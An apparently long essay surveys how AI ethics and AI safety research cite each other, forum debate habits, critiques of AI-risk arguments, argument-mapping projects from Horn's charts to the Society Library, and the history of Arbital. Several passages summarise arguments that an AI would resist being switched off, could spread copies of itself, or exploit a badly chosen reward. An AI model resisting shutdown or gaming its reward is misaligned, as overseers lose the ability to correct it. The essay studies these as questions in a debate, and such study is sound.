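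The two researchers checked the model's scores by grading 272 papers themselves. At first they agreed with it only moderately, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own grades where they found the reasons justified, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Because the model's reasons influenced the revised grades, the lower figures are the better guide to its accuracy. The main result hardly changes, because the number of papers not classed as disengaged only fell from 172 to 163.

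About a quarter of the ethics papers refer to AI safety, while 40% of the safety papers refer to AI ethics. Most of these references are passing mentions. Of the ethics papers that refer to safety, 5.5% reject its framing outright, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that refer to ethics. Some of the ethics papers argue, for example, that fears of losing control assume deployed systems work better than they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's example of this argument dates from 2022, and the argument can go out of date, like the claim that AGI is far away.

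Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who work side by side without discussing their differences may rediscover each other's concepts without citing them. They don't count such cases, but they find the conditions for them, since both fields work mostly separately on misleading benchmarks, opaque models and how to learn what people value.

### Links, nicknames and comment threads

Neither study covers LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where a lot of the argument about AI risk appears. Roytburg and Miller included only work that had gone through a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for peer review, but acknowledged that their data may miss what happens on the forums.

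Forum writers usually credit earlier work by turning a few words into a link. This is better than a reference for someone reading on a screen, since the source is one click away. But the linked words may not include an author, title or date. Grace, for instance, introduces Yudkowsky's essay on the fragility of value with the words "Eliezer argued that value is fragile", which identifies the essay only to regular readers. Citation indexes mostly don't record these links, so it would be hard to repeat Chen and colleagues' study on a forum. Details can also be lost when academics turn a forum post into a formal reference. Roytburg and Miller, for example, list a post called *Outer vs. inner misalignment* with "Alignment Forum" as its author.

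The comments below one essay show several of these habits together. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the case for AI catastrophe for lacking empirical evidence. They published the essay on their company Mechanize's website, and someone else copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter there answered that Eliezer had anticipated the demand for empirical evidence "in the sequences", and gave a bare link to a page on "logical rudeness". Readers have to know that the sequences are a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that logical rudeness is, roughly, dodging an argument instead of answering it. Even then, they have to work out for themselves how the reply applies to Barnett and colleagues, because the comment only names it.

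Other commenters wrote out their replies, some of them good. But the replies appear only under the forum's copy of the essay, so people who read it on the company's site won't see them. Commenters can improve an argument three times in a thread while newcomers still answer the original version at the top of the page.

Some people in AI safety have encouraged forum writers to put their more substantial posts on arXiv, a large preprint server, where academics are more likely to find and cite them. Joe Carlsmith, for example, circulated his long report on power-seeking AI on the forums before putting it on arXiv, and Swoboda and colleagues cite the arXiv version. Their reference list includes nothing from any of the three forums. One drawback of moving a post to arXiv is that its comments stay on the forum.

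### Who ignores whom

Forum writers complain that academics ignore their work, and Swoboda and colleagues' paper is a fair example. It examines arguments against existential risk from AI but doesn't cite Grace's list of counterarguments, which had been online for more than two years. The paper does cite blog posts by David Thorstad and Erich Grunewald, so a rule against informal sources can't explain the omission. The paper is weaker for the omission, because several of the gaps Grace identifies in the case for AI risk concern how far an AI's goals could stray from ours before the result was a disaster, and none of the three arguments it examines addresses this.

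Academics complain, conversely, that forum writers ignore philosophy and social science and credit one another with ideas that scholars had already published. In one small example, the commenter mentions only Yudkowsky on logical rudeness, although the philosopher Peter Suber had written about it in the 1980s. As for social science, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects in designing it, are almost absent from the safety literature. Their evidence comes from papers, though, and forum posts could be better or worse.

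Forum users sometimes correct one another. Another commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues disputed that Yudkowsky or MIRI deserved credit for predicting how today's AI systems misbehave, and pointed to a 1998 paper on a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers had rewarded the program for heading towards a goal but hadn't penalised it for heading away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. Researchers therefore knew before MIRI existed that a program might exploit a badly chosen reward, which makes part of the idea older than many forum readers may suppose. The example doesn't show that MIRI's predictions were wrong, or that the bicycle researchers saw any danger in more capable systems.

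### No standard text to answer

A canonical statement of an argument is the one text that both sides accept as the version to cite and criticise. Barnett and colleagues complain that the argument for AI risk lacks one. They write that they would like to answer their critics but there is "no standard argument to respond to", so they settle for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest available.

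One of their main objections is to the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that what a trained AI ends up wanting will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think this makes training more like bringing up a child, and that most children raised to believe lending at interest is wrong do believe it. A commenter objected that training adjusts the connections through a simple scoring rule and a standard update formula, both of which would easily fit in DNA, so direct access to the connections doesn't by itself give fine control over the result. The commenter seems right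 about current practice, but the objection doesn't undermine the comparison with upbringing, since parents don't have fine control either.

The commenters also argued about whether Barnett and colleagues had answered the right text. One agreed that no single text speaks for everyone, but said that critics could read several and answer the strongest version, as academics do. In that version, preferences that differ from what people collectively want are enough to make an AI dangerous, even if they aren't alien. Another commenter replied that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and that critics can reasonably expect their newest book to state that argument best.

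Both commenters have a point. A critic who answers the book hasn't answered people who hold a different version, and they can say that the critic attacked the wrong target. But if the critic builds a stronger version from several sources, it may be one that nobody holds. The versions also differ in substance. Showing that rapid self-improvement is impossible would refute Swoboda and colleagues' version, which includes it as a step, but would barely weaken Grace's.

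The whole argument has no standard text, but that is a weaker excuse for ignoring its parts. Omohundro's 2008 paper is close to a standard statement of why a machine would resist being switched off, and people on both sides have cited it for years. Barnett and colleagues don't discuss that premise, though they accept that some future AI systems will be powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances. They expect people to notice and correct problems at that stage.

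### A list written before the reading

Grace wrote the 2022 list of counterarguments while preparing a set of web pages on the arguments for AI risk and the replies to them. Grace planned to read what others had written, but wrote the list before doing so, and is unusually honest that it is not a literature review. As a result, neither readers nor, by Grace's own account, Grace could tell which of the gaps it describes are new.

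Some of the gaps are useful to know about even if they aren't new. Omohundro had argued that an agent with circular preferences would notice the waste and fix them. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, doesn't care whether it has bananas or oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now rates bananas, oranges and pears the same, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that failed repairs of this kind are rarer than successful ones, but doesn't know. If that is right, agents would tend to fix circular preferences, but Omohundro had wanted something closer to a law.

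Grace also argues that the risk argument depends on how far training can miss its target before the result is a catastrophe, which nobody has worked out. People's values differ, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. An AI whose goals fell within the range of human values would be no worse in this respect. So someone has to show that training will miss by too much, not just that it will miss slightly.

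After each gap, Grace describes what the world might look like if the gap matters, which makes the list easier to check than most writing on the subject. In one description from 2022, customers mostly want systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies now sell agents to the public, so that part of the description no longer fits. A reader could mark the entry as out of date without settling any of the philosophy.

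### Three objections from the newspapers

Swoboda and colleagues had few scholarly statements of the sceptics' case to work from, apart from exceptions such as a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. So they collected remarks from interviews, editorials and blog posts and rebuilt them as three formal arguments. The one they call the Distraction Argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
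2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. This follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. For each alleged effect of such talk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept, for instance, that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. Against the claim that politicians are distracted, they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also doubt the second premise, because attention isn't a fixed quantity and worry about one danger may increase interest in others. They conclude that the claims are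 "largely unsupported", though they allow that there may be some distraction.

The verdict seems reasonable for the evidence they had, but that evidence is thin and some of it is now dated. The case that attention to present harms has held up rests largely on Grunewald's 2023 blog post. We can infer little about politicians elsewhere from one governor's decisions in 2024, and members of Congress have since introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which is about losing control of powerful systems. The bill makes the claim about politicians' priorities more plausible than it was, but it doesn't show that they are neglecting anything else.

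Even a sound version of the Distraction Argument would not refute the argument for AI risk. Someone could accept that AI may escape human control and still think that talking about it does more harm than good. The Distraction Argument is about priorities, so people are mistaken when they offer it as a reason to doubt the risk or treat its refutation as support for the risk.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, another of the three, AI becomes an existential danger only through human failings such as carelessness or malice. Since we already have reason to deal with those failings, the argument goes, we have little need for special work on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that some dangers may arise without any particular failing, for example when several careful teams unknowingly produce pieces that are dangerous in combination. If the argument's defenders don't count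 such cases as failings, the argument doesn't cover them. If they do, every technological disaster counts as a failing, and the advice to reduce human failings gives no practical guidance. The remaining argument, which includes the switch-off objection, is that people will have many chances to intervene.

These reconstructions give critics and defenders something definite to argue about, but they aren't canonical. Swoboda and colleagues say they don't attribute the premises to anyone in particular, so any sceptic can deny holding them. Sceptics may also be reluctant to accept a version of their case co-written by someone who works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

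Swoboda and colleagues' paper has already been treated somewhat like the rebuttals that Banobi and colleagues studied in fisheries science. Roytburg and Miller cite it as a source for what the distraction argument claims. They say that they won't judge the argument, which is fair enough in a study of co-authorship, but they don't mention that the paper rejects it.

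## Argument maps, from Turing's nine objections to databases of thousands of claims

Swoboda and colleagues wrote out their opponents' case because the opponents had never set it down in one place. Alan Turing had done much the same for his own opponents in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which the philosophy journal *Mind* published that October, he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments that a machine would ever play well, and spent much of the paper answering nine objections:

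| Objection | Turing's reply |
|---|---|
| Theological: only an immortal soul can think | God could give a soul to a machine if He saw fit |
| Heads in the sand: thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible | People who feel this need consolation more than refutation |
| Mathematical: every machine has some questions it cannot answer correctly | Nobody has proved that people are free of such limits |
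| Consciousness: a machine might write a sonnet but would feel nothing | By that standard, we can't know that other people think either |
| Disabilities: no machine will ever fall in love, enjoy strawberries and so on | People are generalising from the crude machines they have seen |
| Lady Lovelace's: a machine cannot originate anything | Machines often surprise the people who use them |
| Continuity: the nervous system does not work in separate steps, as a digital computer does | The interrogator could not use the difference to tell them apart |
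| Informality: no set of rules covers everything people do, so people are not machines | People may still obey laws of nature that nobody has found |
| Extrasensory perception: a telepath could beat the machine at the game | Put the players in a telepathy-proof room |

Turing also noticed connections between the objections. He thought that many of the supposed disabilities were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness, and that the theological objection owed some of its popularity to the wish to feel superior. But he named the source of only a few objections, such as the one from consciousness, which he took from a lecture by the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He doubted that anyone had put the argument from informality quite as he did, so readers can't check whether he was being fair to it.

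The last entry has aged worst. Turing called it quite a strong argument because he believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, but few scientists would say that now. A database that copied his list in 1950, along with his opinion of each entry, would have ranked telepathy among the better reasons for doubting that machines can think.

### Seven wall charts

By the 1990s, scholars had replied to Turing and others had answered those replies. Horn (1998), in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, asked an audience to imagine Turing returning from the dead to find out whether everybody now agreed with him. Almost 400 scholars had argued about his question over 48 years, in almost 300 journals and books, but the audience could not have directed him to an overview of where the argument stood.

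Robert Horn, a political scientist at Stanford, set out to supply one with *Can Computers Think?*, a set of seven printed charts, each three feet by four, and a handbook. Jeffrey Yoshimi, a philosopher on Horn's team, reports in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004) that the team read more than 400 articles and books between 1992 and 1997 and extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors. They sorted these into 77 regions, each with its own question, such as whether computers can be creative. One whole chart covers the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

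Each box on a chart summarises one argument in wording close to the author's, so a single article may fill several boxes. The links between boxes are labelled "supported by", "disputed by" or "interpreted as", which marks a place where somebody recasts an earlier claim. A further label, "anticipated by", marks an objection that writers raise against their own argument in order to answer it. The arrows point from earlier arguments to later ones to show the reading order, and don't mean that one claim proves or disproves another.

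Yoshimi requires three things of a "disputed by" link. The later author must intend a reply, the reply's conclusion must contradict some statement in the earlier argument, and the reply must be relevant. A mapmaker usually starts with the author's intent and then checks the other two conditions. To test relevance, Yoshimi turns the earlier claim into a question and asks whether the reply tries to answer it. Suppose someone claims that a computer that passes Turing's test can think. A critic who replies that computers can't be creative hasn't addressed whether such a computer can think, so the mapmaker should put the criticism somewhere else.

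Horn's team also had 11 criteria for admitting an argument. It had to have appeared in an established publication. When several people had made the same argument, the team chose the earliest or best-known version. They left out nitpicking, redundant exchanges, and anything too tentative, but included a few outrageous claims to make the maps livelier.

These criteria suit a debate that scholars conduct in journals and books. They would exclude much of the debate about AI risk, because Horn rejected newsgroups, electronic forums and emails as too ephemeral. Russell's argument with LeCun on Facebook would not have qualified until it was formally published, and neither would many of the forum posts and comments on tools and agents. The criterion about tentative arguments would also be a problem, because many careful people say only that AI might cause a disaster.

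### Lady Lovelace's thread

The objection Turing named after Ada Lovelace is a good one for trying out the method. It is the oldest on his list with a named author, and Arthur Samuel used a version of it against Norbert Wiener in 1960. With Horn's links, the opening moves would look like this:

1. In 1842 Lovelace writes that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do.
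2. *Interpreted as.* In 1949 Douglas Hartree takes this to be about the machines of Lovelace's time, which leaves open whether somebody could build one that learns.
3. *Supported by.* Turing agrees, and adds that the Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, so if any such machine can originate something, the Engine could have too.
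4. *Interpreted as.* Turing recasts the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise.
5. *Disputed by.* Turing says that machines surprise him very often, largely because he doesn't calculate carefully enough what they will do.
6. *Disputed by (anticipated by Turing).* A critic replies that the surprise comes from a creative act in Turing's own mind and is no credit to the machine.
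7. *Disputed by.* Turing answers that finding something surprising takes the same creative act whether the cause is a machine, a person or a book.

The problem starts at the fourth move. *What got lost in translation* (2021) argues that surprise is a poor stand-in for originality. People are often surprised simply because their memory and reasoning are limited. Even a deeper surprise may come from a rainbow, which involves no attempt at originality. Yoshimi's relevance test supports the same conclusion. The question is whether a machine can originate anything, and the surprises Turing describes are relevant only if surprising someone is much the same as originating something.

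Turing gives a better reply to Lovelace later in the paper, where he discusses machines that learn. He expects their teachers to be largely ignorant of what is going on inside them, which makes it strange to insist, as Lovelace did, that such a machine does only what we know how to order it to do. He made this argument ten years before Wiener used checkers programs against much the same objection. An argument map that included only the paper's numbered replies would omit it.

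Later philosophers turned Lovelace's objection into a test, which a machine passes, roughly, when its designer can't explain how it produced its output. Today's large neural networks would often pass, because their developers struggle to explain what the networks do, but this may show only that they are hard to understand. The objection has persisted. *Granny Objections to Computers' Having Minds* (Harnad, 2001) lists 11 objections for teaching, and the first two are both Lovelace's.

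### The shape of a debate

Yoshimi used the charts to describe debates in general. A thread is a chain of arguments in which each disputes the one before. A debate is a tree of threads that all start from one claim, the root. The debate's length is the number of arguments in its longest thread, and its spread is the number of arguments that dispute the root directly.

The claim "people can always switch a dangerous AI off" can serve as a root. Omohundro disputes it with the chess robot that has a reason to stay on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues limit his argument by describing a robot that leaves its switch alone because it is unsure what people want. Conitzer then objects that training may fail to give a robot the objective their game assumes. Counting the root, this thread has a length of four. Three other replies also dispute the root directly: copies of the AI could spread like viruses,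 nobody might notice the danger in time, and people might depend on the system. Together with Omohundro's reply, they give the root a spread of four.

The example doesn't fit the scheme perfectly, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Omohundro and build on his argument but also limit it, so their paper needs both a support link and a dispute link to his. Yoshimi counts drawing on earlier work as a kind of support, but each argument on the printed charts could attach to only one other, mainly to keep the arrows from tangling. When an argument had several targets, the team split it into slightly different versions and placed each where it applied.

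Yoshimi found that threads seldom run beyond five or six arguments, because later replies tend to wander off topic. Many more arguments can attack the root directly, and he had seen debates with more than 10 or 20 that did. The threads are short partly because the mapmakers cut redundant rounds and started a new thread whenever the subject drifted. If the pattern holds despite this, someone compiling a record of rebuttals would spend most of their effort finding distinct objections and much less following each one to its end.

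A good map in Yoshimi's sense also leaves out most of what happens in a live argument, including repetition, irrelevant replies and concessions. Somebody who unknowingly repeats an old objection adds no box to the map, and neither does somebody who still disagrees but gives no new reason. Only an improved version of the objection gets its own box. That suits readers who want to know what the arguments are, but the map doesn't show how often people raise an objection or whether anyone has given it up. When Luke Muehlhauser conceded that his institute had never clearly answered the argument for tools, he made no new argument, so his concession would not need a box.

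### Who used the charts and who updated them

Yoshimi wrote that a map of a live debate stops newcomers from repeating old moves. Nobody on the project seems to have tested this. In a 1997 conference abstract, *Using Argumentation Analysis to Examine History and Status of a Major Debate*, Horn, Yoshimi and colleagues reported that professors and students had found many advantages in the unfinished charts, which then held almost 600 claims. A graduate student told the team that the charts would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year of graduate school. Horn also admitted that many scholars who saw the charts asked, "So, what's the answer?" and that the charts' neutrality frustrated many students.

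Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, illustrates the need for such maps by imagining someone writing about the Turing test who has to work out "who-said-what-to-whom" from a huge pile of papers spanning 50 years. Reasoning Lab's *Argument Mapping*, a page of teaching resources, calls the charts a "classic series of maps", and DebateGraph's *Can computers think?* quotes an admirer who hailed Horn as "the new Mercator" when they came out. A reader of DebateGraph's post who followed Wittgenstein thought virtually all the boxes on the maps were confused. The post's author replied that a map may be a confused picture of a clear debate or a clear picture of a confused one. This distinction is fair, but neither kind of map is much use to someone who thinks the root question makes no sense.

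The evidence that argument maps help in the classroom is stronger. Twardy, in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that teaching with computer-based maps improved critical thinking more than three times as much as other methods did. But those students benefited from working out the structure of arguments themselves, so we can't infer that people who consult somebody else's map will avoid repeating old objections.

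DebateGraph acknowledged in a post that the printed charts could not be kept up to date. A small team had needed years to make them, and the debate had since moved on. In the same post, also carried in Open to Persuasion's *Can computers think?* (2007), DebateGraph announced that it had copied the charts, with Horn's blessing, into an online map that anyone could edit. Separately, a visitor to the Open University spent a few weeks modelling the charts in a program called ClaiMapper, according to the university's *Work on Robert Horn's "Great Debate" Map*.

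Neither announcement assigned anyone to read new papers and add their arguments. A map that anyone can edit can be updated, but somebody still has to apply the criteria, and Horn's were hard to apply. The printed charts also predate any machine that could pass the oral examination Turing imagined, in which an examiner asks the author of a sonnet why "a spring day" wouldn't do as well as "a summer's day". Language models now handle such questions easily, so a reader who relied only on the charts would miss some of the most relevant evidence.

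### Maps of AI risk

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah posted a diagram of important and controversial hypotheses in AI alignment, which they hoped would help researchers find the sources of their disagreements. It includes the disagreement over whether advanced AI will be an agent or, as Drexler suggested, a collection of services. The arrows show which hypotheses bear on others, though not necessarily by strict implication.

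Cottier and Shah left out premises they considered uncontroversial among people who work on AI safety, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. That keeps the diagram readable, but people outside the field often won't find their objections on it. For example, the Internet Governance Project's writer holds that only living things can have purposes, and so rejects a premise the diagram takes for granted.

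The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, built on this diagram and tried to turn it into a model that could eventually produce probabilities. A short example from the modellers shows why they wanted numbers:

1. Comparisons with the brain suggest that we already have enough computing power to run a human-level AI.
2. Against this, training an AI is more like evolving a brain than running one.
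3. If so, the computing power needed is 30 years away.
4. Against this, people can optimise directly for what they want, which is more efficient than evolution.
5. Against this, nobody knows exactly what to optimise for.
6. In support of the fourth claim, people managed to build computer vision anyway.

Horn's links would record that the fourth claim disputes the third, but not how many of the 30 years it removes. The modellers wanted to know both how strong each argument was and what it implied about dates. They used Analytica, a program for quantitative models, and accepted that it was less good at representing conflicting models. Arbital was another attempt to record numbers, a wiki where readers could attach their own probabilities to claims.

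Numbers of this kind go out of date quickly. The diagram dates from 2019 and the MTAIR team's summary report from 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so anyone who uses either now has to check its entries against several years of later evidence. One proposal for mapping debates about AI would automate part of this work by having software flag every claim that depended, directly or indirectly, on an assumption somebody had marked as false. That would help with outdated rebuttals, provided somebody noticed that the assumption had failed.

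### What 8,000 hours produced

A large argument map can take thousands of hours to build. Jamie Joyce heads the Society Library, a non-profit that maps public controversies. Joyce's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* describes the library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. The map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references, including seismic safety hearings and activists' TikToks. Researchers spent roughly 8,000 hours on it and stopped when the grant ran out. Joyce says the map is still messy and too large to fit on a screen all at once.

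Joyce's own figures come to a little over 80 minutes per entry, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

A record of rebuttals could be much smaller. It would be cheaper mainly because it wouldn't trace every claim back to its evidence. Suppose it covered 100 objections and gave each one five entries, in line with Yoshimi's observation about threads. At the Diablo Canyon rate, the 500 entries would take about 680 hours, or roughly four months of one person's time. That is probably too low, because a philosophical argument takes longer to summarise fairly than a line from a public hearing, and the estimate includes no time for updating. But a modest grant could cover even three times as much work.

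Joyce expects language models to do much of this work and says that the Society Library now builds maps ten times the size, but gives no figures for their cost or error rate. Deciding who has really answered whom may also be hard for models. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to grade papers, its grades at first agreed only moderately with their own. If a map's "disputed by" links were no more reliable than that, a person would need to check them, and checking a link properly means reading both arguments.

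OpenAI's policy team has asked the Society Library for maps, according to Joyce. If these maps cover AI policy, OpenAI may be among the first to use a large map of the debate about the kind of systems it builds.

### Alexander and Joyce

Joyce gave these figures in May 2026 in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who often hears from people who want to fix public debate and always turns down their grant applications. His Astral Codex Ten post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* explains why. Joyce had the language model Claude rewrite the reply in Alexander's style, for fun, and also used it to mention that the Society Library was looking for grants. Neither Joyce nor Alexander is therefore a neutral judge of whether argument maps deserve money.

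Alexander's first complaint is that real arguments don't break down into premises and conclusions. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, we can't tell whether lockdowns are bad without working out how much they hurt the economy, how much good they did, and how to compare the two. Someone else may oppose lockdowns on civil rights grounds, whatever their harms and benefits. He thinks adding more circles to the diagram only makes it harder to use.

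Joyce answers that a serious map includes all those further questions, each with its own evidence and counterarguments. The Society Library uses more than 20 kinds of link, including "makes less probable", while Horn used three. This answers the charge that maps are too simple, but a reader who has seen every argument about Diablo Canyon still has to decide how much an earthquake risk matters compared with the benefits of keeping the plant open. Joyce says that the software can also express probabilities and that users can apply whatever weights they want.

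Alexander's complaint is mostly a reason for a record of rebuttals not to give verdicts. Marking an objection "answered" requires weighing the reply, and people who start from different assumptions will weigh it differently. A record that only lists the replies doesn't require that judgment. Some objections can also be usefully divided into separate claims. Splitting "we can always switch it off" into four made it possible to see which reply answered which speaker, without deciding how strong any reply was. "AGI is too far away to worry about" is closer to Alexander's lockdown example, since it depends on comparing two lengths of time. An entry on it would need dated estimates of both to be of much use.

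He also argues that disputes rarely come from false facts or named fallacies. He had been on a panel about why people disagree about AI risk, and its closest thing to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and expect slow change. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worried experts differed in much the same way after eight weeks of argument. Joyce accepts the point, and it is a good reason not to expect a map to produce agreement. But with a record of the dispute, a sceptic could still avoid reading a rebuttal they have already rejected, or a defender could see that the sceptic distrusts long theoretical arguments and that another example of a robot protecting its switch won't help.

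However, the claim about facts is too strong for some objections in the AI debate. Whether people can stop every copy of a system depends partly on which chips it needs and who controls them. Such facts can change within a year, and a list of replies without dates would not show the change.

Alexander argues that a debate app needs two people who want to argue about the same thing at about the same time, and he thinks people who post on the internet mostly want to embarrass their opponents and move on. These objections apply to tools for live debate but hardly at all to a reference work. Joyce compares the users of a map to the judges and law students who read a trial record that the two lawyers don't need. *Computer supported argument maps as a policy memory* (Renton and Macintosh, 2007) had similarly proposed maps that would let citizens follow a public debate and join in.

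But a reference work also needs readers, and people will look up an objection's history only if they suspect it has one. An opinion writer who thinks of the off-switch objection probably doesn't. Joyce names clients, including a senator and a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions. Many of them want a report, a briefing or a model for making a decision, which the Society Library produces from the map. These clients are better evidence that people will pay for research than that they will consult a map themselves.

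Alexander's remaining objection is that nothing like this has caught on in two thousand years of arguing. Joyce replies that it has, and cites Plato's dialogues and Thomas Aquinas, whose *Summa Theologica* sets out objections and answers them one by one. Turing's paper does the same on a smaller scale. These are good precedents for recording objections with their replies, but they are all prose, so they don't show that boxes and arrows add anything. Wikipedia, Joyce's other example, shows that volunteers can maintain an enormous reference work on contested subjects, but it is also prose, and Joyce agrees that it isn't an argument map.

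The shortage of users that Alexander predicts may be more a shortage of contributors than of readers. People who have tried Kialo, a public website that arranges arguments for and against a claim in a tree, complain that its entries seldom cite sources and that it is hard to tell which arguments matter. One of them added that writers can gain credit for restating a point well in a blog post but have little chance to do so in a map. Horn's team and the Society Library's researchers avoided this problem because building the maps was their job, though the Diablo Canyon map stopped growing when its funding ended.

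## Arbital: a wiki for explanations and debate that found few writers

Arbital was a website where volunteers would write each explanation and each debate once, so that everyone else could link to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky pitched the idea to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked up similar projects, found "a huge graveyard" and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015, having no better idea for a company. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) recounts the next three years, and Yudkowsky and two other team members checked it before Andreev posted it. In the comments, Andreev adds that Yudkowsky first called the project Zanaduu, a joke about Xanadu, a hypertext system notorious for decades of delay.

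### An argument that happens once

Wikipedia ended long arguments about facts such as the population of Melbourne. In *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, Yudkowsky hoped Arbital would do the same for complicated disputes. An argument would need to happen only once, and the site would keep all its branches in one place, with some indication of who believed what. *Arbital: fixing online discussion* (2016), a page Andreev edited, said the site would "settle unresolved questions", though it also said that almost none of the necessary features existed yet. Settling questions is much more ambitious than keeping a record of arguments, and eight weeks of organised argument between sceptics and worried experts later failed to do it for AI risk.

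Each page explained one concept and listed its prerequisites. Readers marked the pages they had understood, and the software used those marks to build a reading path to whatever they wanted to learn. According to Arbital's guide to its features, a page could also have tabs, called lenses, that explained the same concept from another angle or with less mathematics.

Arbital organized debates mainly around claims, each a page with a single proposition. Readers gave the claim a probability or marked how much they agreed, and anyone could see how each person had voted. Bloggers could link to the same claim from many posts, so the votes and discussion would gather in one place. The team considered arranging arguments in a tree, with rebuttals branching off assertions, but ruled this out early because trees are hard to read and maintain.

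Suppose that in early 2017 a blogger on Arbital wants to say that we can always switch a dangerous AI off. Under the design, this is roughly what would happen:

1. If the blogger types it as a question, the site lists similar questions, and the answer may already be there.
2. If the blogger puts it in a post, the words link to an existing claim page. Readers can hover over the link for a summary, or open the page to see how others voted.
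3. Anyone who can't see why a machine would object follows a link to the page on the shutdown problem, with a reading path if the terms are unfamiliar.
4. If the blogger reads that page and still disagrees, the vote stays on record under the blogger's name, and a comment can attach to the exact paragraph that failed to convince.
5. If the blogger has a better version of the objection, it gets its own claim page, and later posts can link to that.

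The first three steps are for people who repeat an objection without knowing it has been answered, the fourth is for people who know the answer and still disagree, and the fifth is for objections that come back improved. Horn's charts had no place for someone who still disagreed but had no new reason, whereas here that person can record the disagreement by voting.

The second step was harder than it looks because users could not always tell what a claim meant. One Arbital claim page stated that claims are more useful when they are unambiguous, and its author tried to set an example by specifying "at least 30% more valuable to people sharing models". A commenter who had traded on prediction markets for years voted neutral, having no idea how to tell a world where this was true from one where it was false. Another commenter suggested asking whether two people could both strongly agree with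 a claim while holding opposing views. "We can always switch it off" fails that test, because someone who thinks the machine won't resist and someone who thinks it will resist and lose would both agree with it.

Splitting the sentence into its four separate claims would help only if somebody did it before the voting started. Arbital users debated whether authors should be able to edit a claim after that. Edits might leave people's names attached to a sentence they hadn't voted on, but without edits one user expected "a sea of variants", which would scatter the discussion again.

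The third step leads to *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016). It makes the point about fetching coffee in a sentence, then sets the research problem of designing an AI that suspends itself when someone presses a button and has no incentive either to block the button or to get it pressed. The page is good for a researcher, but it doesn't answer a blogger who thinks that people would notice the danger in time, or that no company would hesitate to cut the power. An opinion writer at a newspaper would never have reached the first step, since the prompts worked only for people already typing on Arbital.

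### Three years and a change of subject

The company planned to solve five problems, roughly in this order: explanation, debate, notification, rating and karma. Notification meant telling people about replies and edits that concerned them. Rating meant finding the good pages without letting authors manipulate the scores, and karma meant deciding how much say each user should have. Yudkowsky set out the design in a 55-page document in late 2015.

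The founders most wanted to explain AI safety, but they reasoned that a site about AI safety written mostly by Yudkowsky would never become a trusted general reference. So when Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined in April 2016, the team concentrated on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and Nate Soares wrote one to logarithms. People liked both guides, though Andreev could not tell whether they liked the format or just the writing.

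At its peak, the site had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom were redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes. The programmers spent months on the software for reading paths, trying to get about 30 pages to line up. In August 2016 they raised $300,000 from about nine investors, and around the same time they concluded that things weren't going well.

They then skipped ahead to debate and rebuilt the site around claims. Arbital announced that the site would grow "slowly and carefully via invites" to protect the quality of discussion. Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. He came back convinced that the plan would fail. Rogstad and Zolayvar disagreed and left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging platform for mathematicians, which he never finished, and then began closing the company and handing the software to MIRI.

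### Why so few people wrote

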